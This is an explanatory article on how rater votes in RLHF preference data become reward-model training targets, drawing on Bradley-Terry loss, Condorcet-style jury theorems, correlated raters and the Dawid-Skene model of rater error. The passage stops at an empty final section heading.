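# Why annotator agreement rates are poor estimates of which response is actually better

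## How rater votes become training targets for a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgements of their responses. Raters, also called annotators or labelers, read two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several stages in training such systems, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and AI judges supply some of the comparisons that once came only from people.

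Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to tell an eight-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A explains in three sentences that sunlight contains every colour, that air scatters blue light more than red, and that blue light therefore reaches the child's eyes from all over the sky. Response B fills a page, names Rayleigh scattering and also discusses red sunsets. Of five raters, three prefer A and two prefer B, so A gets 60 percent of the votes. A developer has to turn that result into a number that a training program can use, but it is not obvious what the 60 percent measures. It might describe only these five people, or everyone the developer could have asked. It might be the chance that A is the better answer, or an indication of how much better A is.

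### Comparison data and the reward model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set the pattern for training reward models, using simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare and stored each remaining answer as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie. Each training target was therefore a number from 0 to 1, even though it came from a single person.

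OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yielded many times that number of pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs, using a language model altered to output one number instead of text. In the last stage, the language model being trained answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters don't see most of these answers, so the score becomes the working definition of a good response, including any mistake about what the votes mean.

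### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Most reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores and d for the difference s(A) − s(B). The model assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 4 gives 98 percent. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the percentages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a response's score on its own is therefore not the probability that the response is correct.

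Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability, p, comes close to a target, t. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −[t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)].

The predicted probability p changes with the score difference d at the rate p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss with respect to d is p − t, where t is the target. Training moves scores against the gradient, so the push on d is t − p.

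The target t can be a hard or soft label. A hard label records a single winner, usually by majority vote, so the sky-blue pair gets t = 1. A soft label is a value between 0 and 1, usually the vote share, so the same pair gets t = 0.6. The two labels affect the scores as follows.

| Score difference d | Predicted probability for A | Push with t = 1 | Push with t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
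| 0.41 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.02 | −0.38 |

With the hard label, the push to separate the two scores shrinks as their difference d grows, but it never reaches zero at any finite d. With the soft label, the push reaches zero at d = ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and beyond that point it reverses and brings the scores back together. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same two expressions for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the choice of target matters there too.

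Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when a pair has several votes, standard practice merges them into a single majority label, discarding the split. They train on soft labels instead, and observe that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller difference between scores.

A third possibility is the posterior label, a soft label set to the estimated probability that A is the better response rather than to the vote share. If the five raters' past record implied a 90 percent chance that A is better, the posterior label would be 0.9, while the ordinary soft label would stay at 0.6.

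### Four quantities behind one percentage

A response's vote share is the fraction of the pair's raters who preferred it. A's vote share is three fifths, with no uncertainty.

The population share is the fraction of a population of raters who would prefer A. The vote share estimates it from a sample, and with five raters the estimate is poor. If the population share is 60 percent, a panel of five splits three to two for A about 35 percent of the time. If it is 40 percent, so that most people would prefer B, the same split occurs about 23 percent of the time. Careless raters add a distortion that more votes do not remove. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If a fifth of all votes are coin flips, a population share of 70 percent produces an expected vote share of only 66 percent. The 2017 paper had already made a similar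 assumption, that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which keeps the predicted probability below 95 percent however far apart the scores are.

Estimating the probability that one response is better requires a standard for "better." For example, the better explanation of why the sky is blue could be the one that more eight-year-olds can repeat in their own words the next day. Someone could run that test, and it would have a result whether or not any rater predicted it. Until then, we can only use the votes and what we know about the raters to estimate how likely A is to win. A three-to-two vote among primary-school teachers who thought about their pupils may be decent evidence. The same vote among people who skimmed both texts is weaker evidence, even though the vote share is 60 percent in both cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may prefer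 a response for its length or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

The quality gap is how much better one response is than the other. By the same test, A might succeed with 71 children in a hundred and B with 69, or A with 80 and B with 40. A large enough trial could make it almost certain that A is better, with a probability near 1, even if the gap is only two children in a hundred. Some developers ask raters directly for the size of the gap. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raters grade their preference on a scale from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and the reward model has to get both the direction and the size of the difference right. According to Lambert, developers more commonly collect such grades and then reduce them to a winner and a loser.

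The Bradley-Terry model separates the share of raters who prefer response A from the probability that A is better more sharply than its use in training suggests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Every response has a fixed true utility, every rater perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution across raters. The probability in the formula is then the chance that a randomly drawn rater picks A, which is the share of the rater population that would pick A. If the assumptions hold and that share is 60 percent, A has the higher utility, so the probability that A is better is 1. The 0.6 reflects the size of the utility difference relative to the spread of the biases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards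 for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes raters under this model as "interchangeable sensors of a single value system". If people like different things, there may be no single true utility for them to perceive, and the population share could be what a developer wants to know.

Published work often conflates the probability that a response is better with the share of people who prefer it. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) call their target the probability that one response is better than the other "on a population level", but they define it by drawing a rater at random from everyone who uses the language, which makes it a population share. They also propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would think the response better. This would have raters predict other people's votes instead of judging how much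 better the response is. To support the assumption that votes are right on average, they cite Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the animal weighed 1,198. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a scale measured the ox's weight independently of the guesses. An average of votes approaches the population share by definition, even if most of the population picks the worse response.

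### When each pair has only one vote

When a pair has only one vote, the share of votes for each response is always 0 or 1, so every label looks hard. Few datasets have several votes per pair. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons had a single labeler because of cost. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four annotations for every comparison, but keeps only one at random to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

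The vote fraction reappears during training because a reward model cannot treat each pair separately. Sun and colleagues quote figures from a public arena where people vote on chatbots, in which 130 models had played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. With that many matches, it makes sense to give each model its own score. But a response in a reward-model dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features it shares with other responses, such as length, tone or the presence of a technical term.

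If a hundred pairs like the sky-blue one, each with a short plain explanation and a long technical one, get one vote each, sixty votes might go to the short response. A reward model that can't distinguish the pairs assigns the same probability p to the short response in each, so its average loss is −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]. This is the loss for a single pair with a soft label of 0.6, and the score difference that minimizes it is again 0.41. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove more generally that two labelling schemes with the same average label have the same expected loss, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. However, graded labels give a less noisy estimate from a limited number of pairs.

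A reward model trained on rater votes does not always learn the share of people who prefer each response. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs can push its prediction for each pair towards that pair's 0 or 1 label, which is one reason developers usually make a single pass through the data. Training on majority labels also distorts the share. If 60 percent of the population prefers the short response in every pair and five raters vote on each, the short response wins the majority about 68 percent of the time, so a model trained on the winners learns 68 percent instead of 60. With more raters per pair, this figure approaches 100 percent.

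Pooling mixes raters as well as pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when votes depend on something missing from the data, such as who the rater is, the fitted scores follow the Borda count. This voting rule ranks each response by the share of votes it would win, on average, against all the alternatives. Fitting one set of scores to everybody's votes produces this ranking even if nobody chooses the rule.

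### Agreement between raters

Papers on preference data rarely give the vote share for each pair of responses and instead report agreement. Raw agreement is the proportion of cases in which two raters make the same choice. Five raters form ten pairs, and when they split three to two, only four of those pairs agree. The sky-blue example therefore has a vote share of 60 percent and a raw agreement of 40 percent.

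Since two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will agree half the time, researchers often correct for chance. The best-known correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual proportion of choices but chose independently. Two raters who pick the left-hand response nine times in ten without reading would agree on 82 percent of pairs, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If chance agreement was 50 percent, their kappa was about 0.45.

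Agreement rate and kappa don't measure accuracy, because neither is calculated using the right answer. Two raters who always pick the longer response agree every time and have a kappa of 1, whether or not longer responses are better. Two raters who each pick the better response 80 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree on 68 percent of pairs (both right on 64 percent, both wrong on 4 percent). If each were right only 20 percent of the time, again independently, they would also agree on 68 percent.

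Published agreement rates are hard to read as quality scores. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labelers with a screening test, then hired a second group without one as a check. The unscreened group had the higher agreement rate, at 77.3 percent. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This suggests the labels became more accurate if the researchers were right. But the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, and reached about 95 percent where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can expose a mistake or persuade a colleague to share it, and the agreement rate rises either way.

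A reward model trained on votes learns to predict votes, whether each label records the fraction of raters who preferred a response or the model learns that fraction from pooled individual votes. Which kind of label produces the better language model can be tested by experiment. A prior question is whether a developer should treat A as having a 60 percent chance of being the better response when three out of five raters prefer it.

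## Jury theorems and the step from votes to probability

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied how far a court could trust the majority of its jurors. His jury theorem applies to any group choosing between two options when one of them is right, so it covers raters too, provided one response is better by some standard. The mathematics shows that a 60 percent vote share seldom means a 60 percent chance of being the better response. A three-to-two vote for response A makes it 65 percent likely to be better with one plausible panel, but only 4 percent likely with another.

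### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet assumed that one option is correct regardless of how people vote, and that each voter has the same probability p of picking it. This probability, called the voter's competence, is above one half. He also assumed that votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right does not change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

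The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the proportion that are correct settles near p, the probability that any one vote is correct. Since p is above one half, the correct side ends up with the majority. Each addition of two raters to a panel of odd size makes a correct majority more likely. The new raters can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both of them vote against it. In that case, one original vote decides the result and the others are tied. Given that tie, the deciding vote is wrong and the new raters correct it with probability (1 − p)p², while it is right and they overturn it with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half.

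If each rater has a probability p = 0.65 of being right, the majority of three is right 72 percent of the time, the majority of five 76 percent and the majority of 51 about 99 percent. When p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. If p = 0.45, the majority of five is right 41 percent of the time and the majority of 51 about 24 percent.

Jury theorems assume that a correct option exists, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the main metaphysical assumption of all such theorems. The test of which explanation more eight-year-olds can repeat the next day satisfies it. For questions without an external answer, Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest counting as correct whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority. Competence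 is then above one half by definition (unless the population splits evenly), because a rater drawn at random sides with the population's majority more often than not. But the question is then about the population share again, rather than which explanation children remember.

### From a vote to a probability

The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be correct. A developer already has the votes and wants the probability that response A is better given those votes. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, distinguishes the two probabilities and derives the second.

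Suppose a raters choose A and b choose B. If A is better, the probability of exactly these votes is p^a(1 − p)^b. If B is better, it is (1 − p)^a p^b. Dividing the first by the second leaves (p/(1 − p))^(a − b), since each vote for B cancels one vote for A. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

odds that A is better = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(a − b).

If A and B seemed equally likely to be better before the vote, the prior odds are 1. Apart from the prior odds, the formula depends only on competence and the margin, a − b, not on the number of raters or the vote share. Condorcet knew the result for even prior odds, and List extended it to other priors.

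With p = 0.65, each vote in A's margin multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. A three-to-two vote for A has a margin of 1, so the probability that A is better is 0.65, the same as after a single vote. A five-to-nothing vote raises the odds to 22 to 1, a probability of 0.957. A vote of 30 to 20 has the same 60 percent vote share as three to two, but its margin of 10 gives odds of 488 to 1, a probability of 0.998.

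The soft label is 0.6 for both votes, so training on it raises the score difference only to 0.41 in each case, while training on a posterior label of 0.998 would raise it to about 6.2. For the 30-to-20 vote, the hard label of 1 is much closer to the posterior label than the soft label is.

In List's own, more extreme example, one jury votes 12 to 0 for guilty and another votes 507 to 493 for guilty. If the jurors in both are equally competent, the second verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes instead of 12. Most people find this hard to believe, and their doubt is reasonable because of how we know the jurors' competence.

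The probability that the majority is right after a particular vote can also differ a good deal from its overall accuracy. A panel of five with p = 0.65 is right 76 percent of the time, averaged over three kinds of result. About 52 percent of votes split three to two, and the majority is right in 65 percent of those. Another 36 percent split four to one, with the majority right in 86 percent, and 12 percent are unanimous, with the panel right in 96 percent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, make the same point about panels of AI systems. With 14 advisers and p = 0.7, the majority is right 94 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent when the panel splits eight to six.

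Prior odds can outweigh a narrow vote. Suppose a strong model wrote A, a weaker one wrote B, and the strong model gives the better answer to 80 percent of prompts, so the prior odds for A are 4 to 1. If raters with p = 0.65 then prefer B by three votes to two, the odds fall to about 2.2 to 1, and A is still 68 percent likely to be better. In List's courtroom case, where the prior probability of guilt is one in a thousand and p = 0.6, guilty votes must outnumber the others by at least 29 before guilt is 99 percent likely. That requires a unanimous vote from a jury of 29 but only 315 votes from a jury of 600.

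### Raters of unequal competence

Real panels mix careful and careless people. If votes are still independent, each rater's vote multiplies the odds by that rater's own p/(1 − p), or divides by it if the vote goes the other way. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum in which every rater has the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the prior odds are even, the panel should choose the response with the larger total weight. This result is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, though Shapley had proved it independently in 1979. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so a vote for A from that person is evidence for B.

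Shapley and Grofman consider a panel with two members of competence 0.9 and three of competence 0.6. Either strong member alone is right 90 percent of the time, while a simple majority of all five is right 87.7 percent of the time. The optimal weights, about 2.2 for each strong member and 0.4 for each weak one, raise accuracy to 92.7 percent. With these weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. The weaker members can therefore improve accuracy, but a simple majority gives them so much influence that the panel does worse than its best member.

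Suppose the panel's three weak raters choose A for the sky-blue pair and its two strong raters choose B. The odds for A are 1.5³ divided by 9², or about 0.04, so the probability that A is better is 4 percent. A soft label would still be 0.6. If the two strong raters and one weak rater had chosen A instead, the label would again be 0.6 and the probability would be 98 percent.

Calculating these weights requires knowing each rater's competence. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call the assumption that competence is known very restrictive and often far from true. Developers have to estimate it, for example by comparing each rater's past votes with other people's.

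### Competence that varies from pair to pair

Competence also depends on the question as much as on the rater. Raters may find it easy to reject an answer full of spelling mistakes and nearly impossible to choose between two proofs.

Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, use this to explain what seems wrong with List's comparison. A unanimous vote suggests an easy question, and a close vote suggests a hard one. They therefore treat competence as unknown, give every value between one half and 1 the same initial weight, and use the vote to update their estimates of both the jurors' competence and the correct verdict. A ten-to-nothing vote then makes the majority 99.95 percent likely to be right. A vote of 56 to 44 has a larger margin but gives a probability of only 88 percent. If the margin stays fixed while the panel grows, the probability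 falls towards one half.

Under their formula, if m of n voters choose the majority option, the chance that the majority is wrong equals the chance of at least m + 1 heads in n + 1 fair coin tosses. For a five-to-nothing vote, this is the chance of six heads in six tosses, or 1 in 64, so the majority is 98 percent likely to be right. The majority's chance of being right is 66 percent for a three-to-two vote and about 92 percent for 30 to 20. The unanimous vote of five is therefore stronger evidence than the 30-to-20 vote when competence is unknown, whereas it was weaker with a known competence of 0.65.

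Using an average competence can therefore give badly wrong estimates. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions for a panel of 14. In one set, every question has p = 0.7. In the other, half have p = 0.51 and half have p = 0.89, so the average is also 0.7. The majority is right 94 percent of the time on the first set and 76 percent on the second. The gap is wider after an eight-to-six vote. In the second set, a vote that close almost never happens on the easy questions, so it nearly always indicates a hard one, and the majority is only about 52 percent likely to be right. The average competence would give 84.5 percent, and the vote share, 57 percent, is also too high.

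Competence may also depend on which response is better. Raters who favour length might pick the better response 80 percent of the time when it is the longer one but 55 percent of the time when it is the shorter one, beating a coin toss in both cases. If they vote 30 to 20 for the longer response, it is only about 5 percent likely to be better, even though the margin formula seems to favour it. Such raters would give the longer response 80 percent of their votes if it were better and 45 percent if it were worse, and 60 percent is closer to what we would expect if it were worse. List proves that when competence differs between the two cases, the margin alone is not enough to determine which response is more likely to be better. The same margin in a larger panel can favour the other response.

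### Misleading items

The assumption so far has been that every rater is right more often than wrong on every pair, which probably fails for some pairs in any large dataset. A response may contain a confident error that most people don't notice, or a correct answer may look wrong to anyone who knows only the popular version of the subject. If competence on a pair is 0.45, A is only 12 percent likely to be better after a 30-to-20 vote in its favor. More votes with the same split would lower that probability further, but someone who assumed competence was above one half would become more confident that A is better.

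Usually nobody knows which pairs are misleading. Suppose one pair in ten has a competence of 0.35 and the rest have 0.65. A 30-to-20 split is equally common on both kinds, so it gives no clue about which kind this is. On an ordinary pair the majority is right with probability 0.998, and on a misleading pair with probability 0.002. The overall probability is

0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.002 ≈ 0.90.

Adding raters cannot raise the probability that the majority's choice is better above 0.90, because more votes can show which response most people choose but not whether this is one of the pairs on which most people choose wrongly.

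The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this ceiling. Its "competence-sensitive" jury theorem lets competence vary with the circumstances of the decision, as long as it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Sometimes the evidence available to everyone does not settle the question. However many raters read two explanations of why the sky is blue, they can't see what a class of children will remember tomorrow.

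A higher vote share can even make a response less likely to be the better one. If one pair in ten is still misleading, but competence on those pairs is 0.2, raters pick the worse response on them more often than they pick the better one on ordinary pairs. A 30-to-20 vote for A then leaves A 99.7 percent likely to be better, while a 40-to-10 vote leaves it only about 37 percent likely. Ordinary pairs tend to produce majorities of around 65 percent and misleading ones majorities of around 80 percent, so an unusually large majority suggests that the pair is misleading. These numbers are invented, and a developer would need to know a great deal about the raters to use the effect. But the example shows that even the direction of the relationship between vote share and probability depends on assumptions about the raters.

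### Correlated votes and the effective number of votes

Misleading items are one source of error correlation, the tendency of raters to be wrong on the same pairs. Even raters who work alone may not vote independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never meet still share evidence, concepts and working conditions, and that anything that affects several votes at once correlates them. Raters for the same project read the same guidelines and may all distrust short answers. If a false claim has fooled one of them, it is more likely to have fooled the others.

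Copying is the simplest case of dependence between raters. If four of five raters copy the fifth's vote for A, the vote share is 100 percent, but the panel has supplied only one independent judgement. With p = 0.65, the probability that A is better is therefore 0.65, not the 0.957 that five independent votes would give.

Most correlation is less complete than that. Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem in 1992 to votes with pairwise correlations, and survey statisticians have a convenient formula for the loss of information, usually named after Leslie Kish. If n votes each have the same variance and every pair of votes has correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent votes. The effective number of votes is therefore

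n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between raters' errors, not the raw agreement rate. With r = 0.25, five raters are worth 2.5 independent ones. Adding 45 more raises that only to 3.8, and no panel can exceed 1/r, or 4. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit that found nine AI judges worth only about two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

The formula gives a rough correction to the margin. With r = 0.1, fifty raters count as about 8.5 independent votes, so a 30-to-20 split counts as a margin of about 1.7. At p = 0.65, the probability that the majority is right drops from 0.998 to about 0.74. The correction is approximate because Kish's formula describes the variance of an average, not the probability that a majority is right, and that probability can differ between two panels with the same pairwise correlation.

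Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three in which each member is right 70 percent of the time and the correlation between votes is about 0.52. The majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than if the votes were independent. Shapley and Grofman give an example with negative correlation, in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right 81 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for independent voters with the same average competence. But a unanimous vote is always wrong, because at least one of the three voters is always wrong.

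In most practical cases, the worry is that raters share the same mistakes, which makes unanimity less reassuring. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all 14 will be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, a moderate correlation between advisers raised this to about one in 2,000, and a stronger correlation raised it to about one in 66.

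When a developer knows where the correlation comes from, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing the voters into blocs that are roughly independent of each other and treating each bloc as one voter. Suppose the sky-blue pair gets three votes for A from copies of the same AI judge, which always agree, and two votes for B from people working separately. Treating the copies as one voter leaves one vote for A and two for B. If the judge and the people each have p = 0.65, A is 35 percent likely to be better, even though it got 60 percent of the original votes.

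### When the vote share matches the probability

The vote share can equal the probability that A is better. After a three-to-two vote, A is 60 percent likely to be better if the raters are independent and each has a competence of exactly 0.60. After a 30-to-20 vote, the same probability requires a competence of about 0.51, which is barely better than chance. The vote share can therefore match the probability in both cases only if the raters are less competent in the larger panel.

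List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, asks when the probability would depend only on the vote share and not on the size of the panel. He proves that, with independent votes, this happens only if competence p falls with the number of voters n according to p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n)), for some positive constant k. Competence might fall because people put in less effort on larger panels, but there is no particular reason for it to follow this curve. The curve also falls so fast that Condorcet's theorem fails, and adding raters no longer makes the majority almost certain to be right. Even if competence did follow the curve, the vote share would determine the probability but not generally equal it.

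The table compares the vote share with the probability under four sets of assumptions. All four sets assume even prior odds and votes that are independent once the competence on the pair is fixed.

| Vote for A | Vote share | p = 0.65 on every pair | p = 0.45 on every pair | One pair in ten misleading (0.35, otherwise 0.65) | Competence unknown, between 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
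| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 30 to 20 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A unanimous vote share always overestimates the probability that the chosen response is better, unless the raters are infallible. When the panel is divided, the vote share can be too high or too low. With large panels of reasonably competent, independent raters, it is usually far too low, and a soft label based on it omits most of the evidence in the votes.

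Which of these cases applies depends on the raters' competence on the particular pair. Independence also matters, and the two assumptions are linked. The raters' votes may be close to independent given everything they share, such as the guidelines, the misconceptions and the wording of the responses. Competence then requires that people in exactly that situation tend to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between the two premises, because the more shared influences we hold fixed to secure independence, the harder it is to believe that competence always stays above one half.

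A rater's overall accuracy is not enough to convert a vote into a probability that A is better. In the example with one misleading pair in ten, raters are right 62 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors is only about 0.03. If they vote 30 to 20 for A, A is 90 percent likely to be better. If they were 62 percent accurate on every pair, the same vote would put that probability at 99 percent.

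## The Dawid-Skene model and the reliability of individual raters

Developers who want to weight raters by competence seldom know how competent each rater is. They could measure competence on pairs whose better response they already know, but most requests to a chatbot have no verified answer. Treating one trusted person's judgments as the correct answers creates a new error. Walter and Irwig note that in medical measurement, assuming that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Whenever the senior clinician is wrong and a junior is right, the junior's diagnosis is counted as an error.

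Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the raters' error rates and the right answers together, from the ratings alone. They were studying patient records, where the facts clinicians enter are prone to error and the true values often remain unknown. In the original data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and used a four-point scale to grade the patient's health before an operation. One of them graded the whole set three times, several weeks apart.

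### Confusion matrices and the two steps

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item belongs to one true category that nobody observes. For a pair of responses, the categories are "A is better" and "B is better". The model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. The entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. The entries with l = k are the rater's chances of being right, and the others show which mistakes the rater tends to make. The model also includes a prevalence πₖ for each category, which is the share of items that belong to it.

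If raters make their errors independently once the truth is fixed, the likelihood of all the votes is

∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ),

where yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on item i. In words, take each possible truth for an item, multiply its prevalence by the chance that every rater would then have answered as they did, and add up the possibilities. Then multiply the results for all the items. The best estimates are the error rates and prevalences that make this number as large as possible.

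The difficulty is circular: the error rates depend on the right answers, and the right answers depend on the error rates. Expectation-maximization (EM) gets round this by alternating between two steps. The expectation step takes the current error rates as correct and applies Bayes' theorem to each item:

P(truth of i is k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ).

The maximization step takes these probabilities as correct and recounts each rater's record:

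θⱼ(k, l) = [sum of P(truth of i is k) over the items that j answered with l] / [sum of P(truth of i is k) over all the items that j answered].

The new prevalence πₖ is the average of P(truth of i is k) over all items, and the cycle starts again. No round lowers the likelihood, but the estimates can converge to a local maximum that is not the highest. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two steps to preference votes, with a tie as a third category, before training a language model on the results.

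Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara vote on the sky-blue pair. The current estimates put Ana's accuracy at 0.9 and Ben's and Cara's at 0.6, whichever response is better, and the prior odds are even. Ana votes for A, while Ben and Cara vote for B. Ana's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and Ben and Cara each divide them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so

odds for A = 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4.

Response A has 33 percent of the votes but a 0.80 probability of being better, which a developer could use as a posterior label. In the maximization step, the pair counts as 0.80 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.20 of one each for Ben and Cara. If Ana has judged 100 pairs and these fractions add up to 88 for her, her new accuracy estimate is 0.88.

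The first round needs a starting guess, and a common choice is the vote share. If Ana's true accuracy is 0.9, the other two raters' is 0.6, and all three have judged a very large number of pairs, the first maximization step estimates Ana's accuracy at only 0.72 and the others' at 0.70. Later rounds widen the gap, but the method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", takes hundreds of rounds to come close to the true values.

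Separate error rates for each category matter when raters lean towards one answer. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter describe a case in which two raters choose category 1 and a more accurate rater chooses category 2. Because only a fifth of items belong to category 1, the probability that the majority is right is 0.11. If the two categories were equally common, it would still be only 0.34. They also show that a rater who answers "1" nine times in ten, regardless of the true category, has no effect on the result, because that vote is equally likely whichever category is correct.

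The same device can handle the earlier raters who favour length, who are right 80 percent of the time when the longer response is better and 55 percent when the shorter one is. Their vote for the longer response multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8, while their vote for the shorter response multiplies that response's odds by 0.55/0.20, or 2.75. But EM can find this difference only if the developer codes the categories as "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better". If the categories are "left" and "right" and the positions are random, the same rater appears 67.5 percent accurate, assuming that the longer response is better half the time.

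### Where the information comes from

It may seem odd that votes can reveal who is accurate when nobody knows a single right answer. The information is in the pattern of agreement. If each rater has one accuracy and errors are independent, two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The agreement rate between two raters gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. Ana and Ben agree on 58 percent of pairs, but so would two raters who are each 70 percent accurate. Adding Cara gives three equations for three unknowns. Ana agrees with Ben and with Cara 58 percent of the time, and Ben and Cara agree with each other 52 percent of the time, so the left-hand sides (twice the agreement rate, minus 1) are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If p is Ana's accuracy, then (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 =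 0.64, so p is 0.9. Her estimated accuracy is higher than Ben's or Cara's because they each agree with her more often than they agree with each other.

The calculation needs at least three raters, enough pairs judged by two or more of them, and errors that are independent given the truth. The data must also record who cast each vote. A dataset with one vote per pair cannot be used because it contains no agreement rates.

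When many raters label each item, the model can estimate individual labels with high certainty even if overall agreement is poor. Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 crowd workers per sentence label the meaning of one of 45 English words. Most sentences got a label with high estimated certainty, including sentences for words on which trained annotators had agreed little. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, though, and can be wrong if the assumptions are.

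### How the estimates fail

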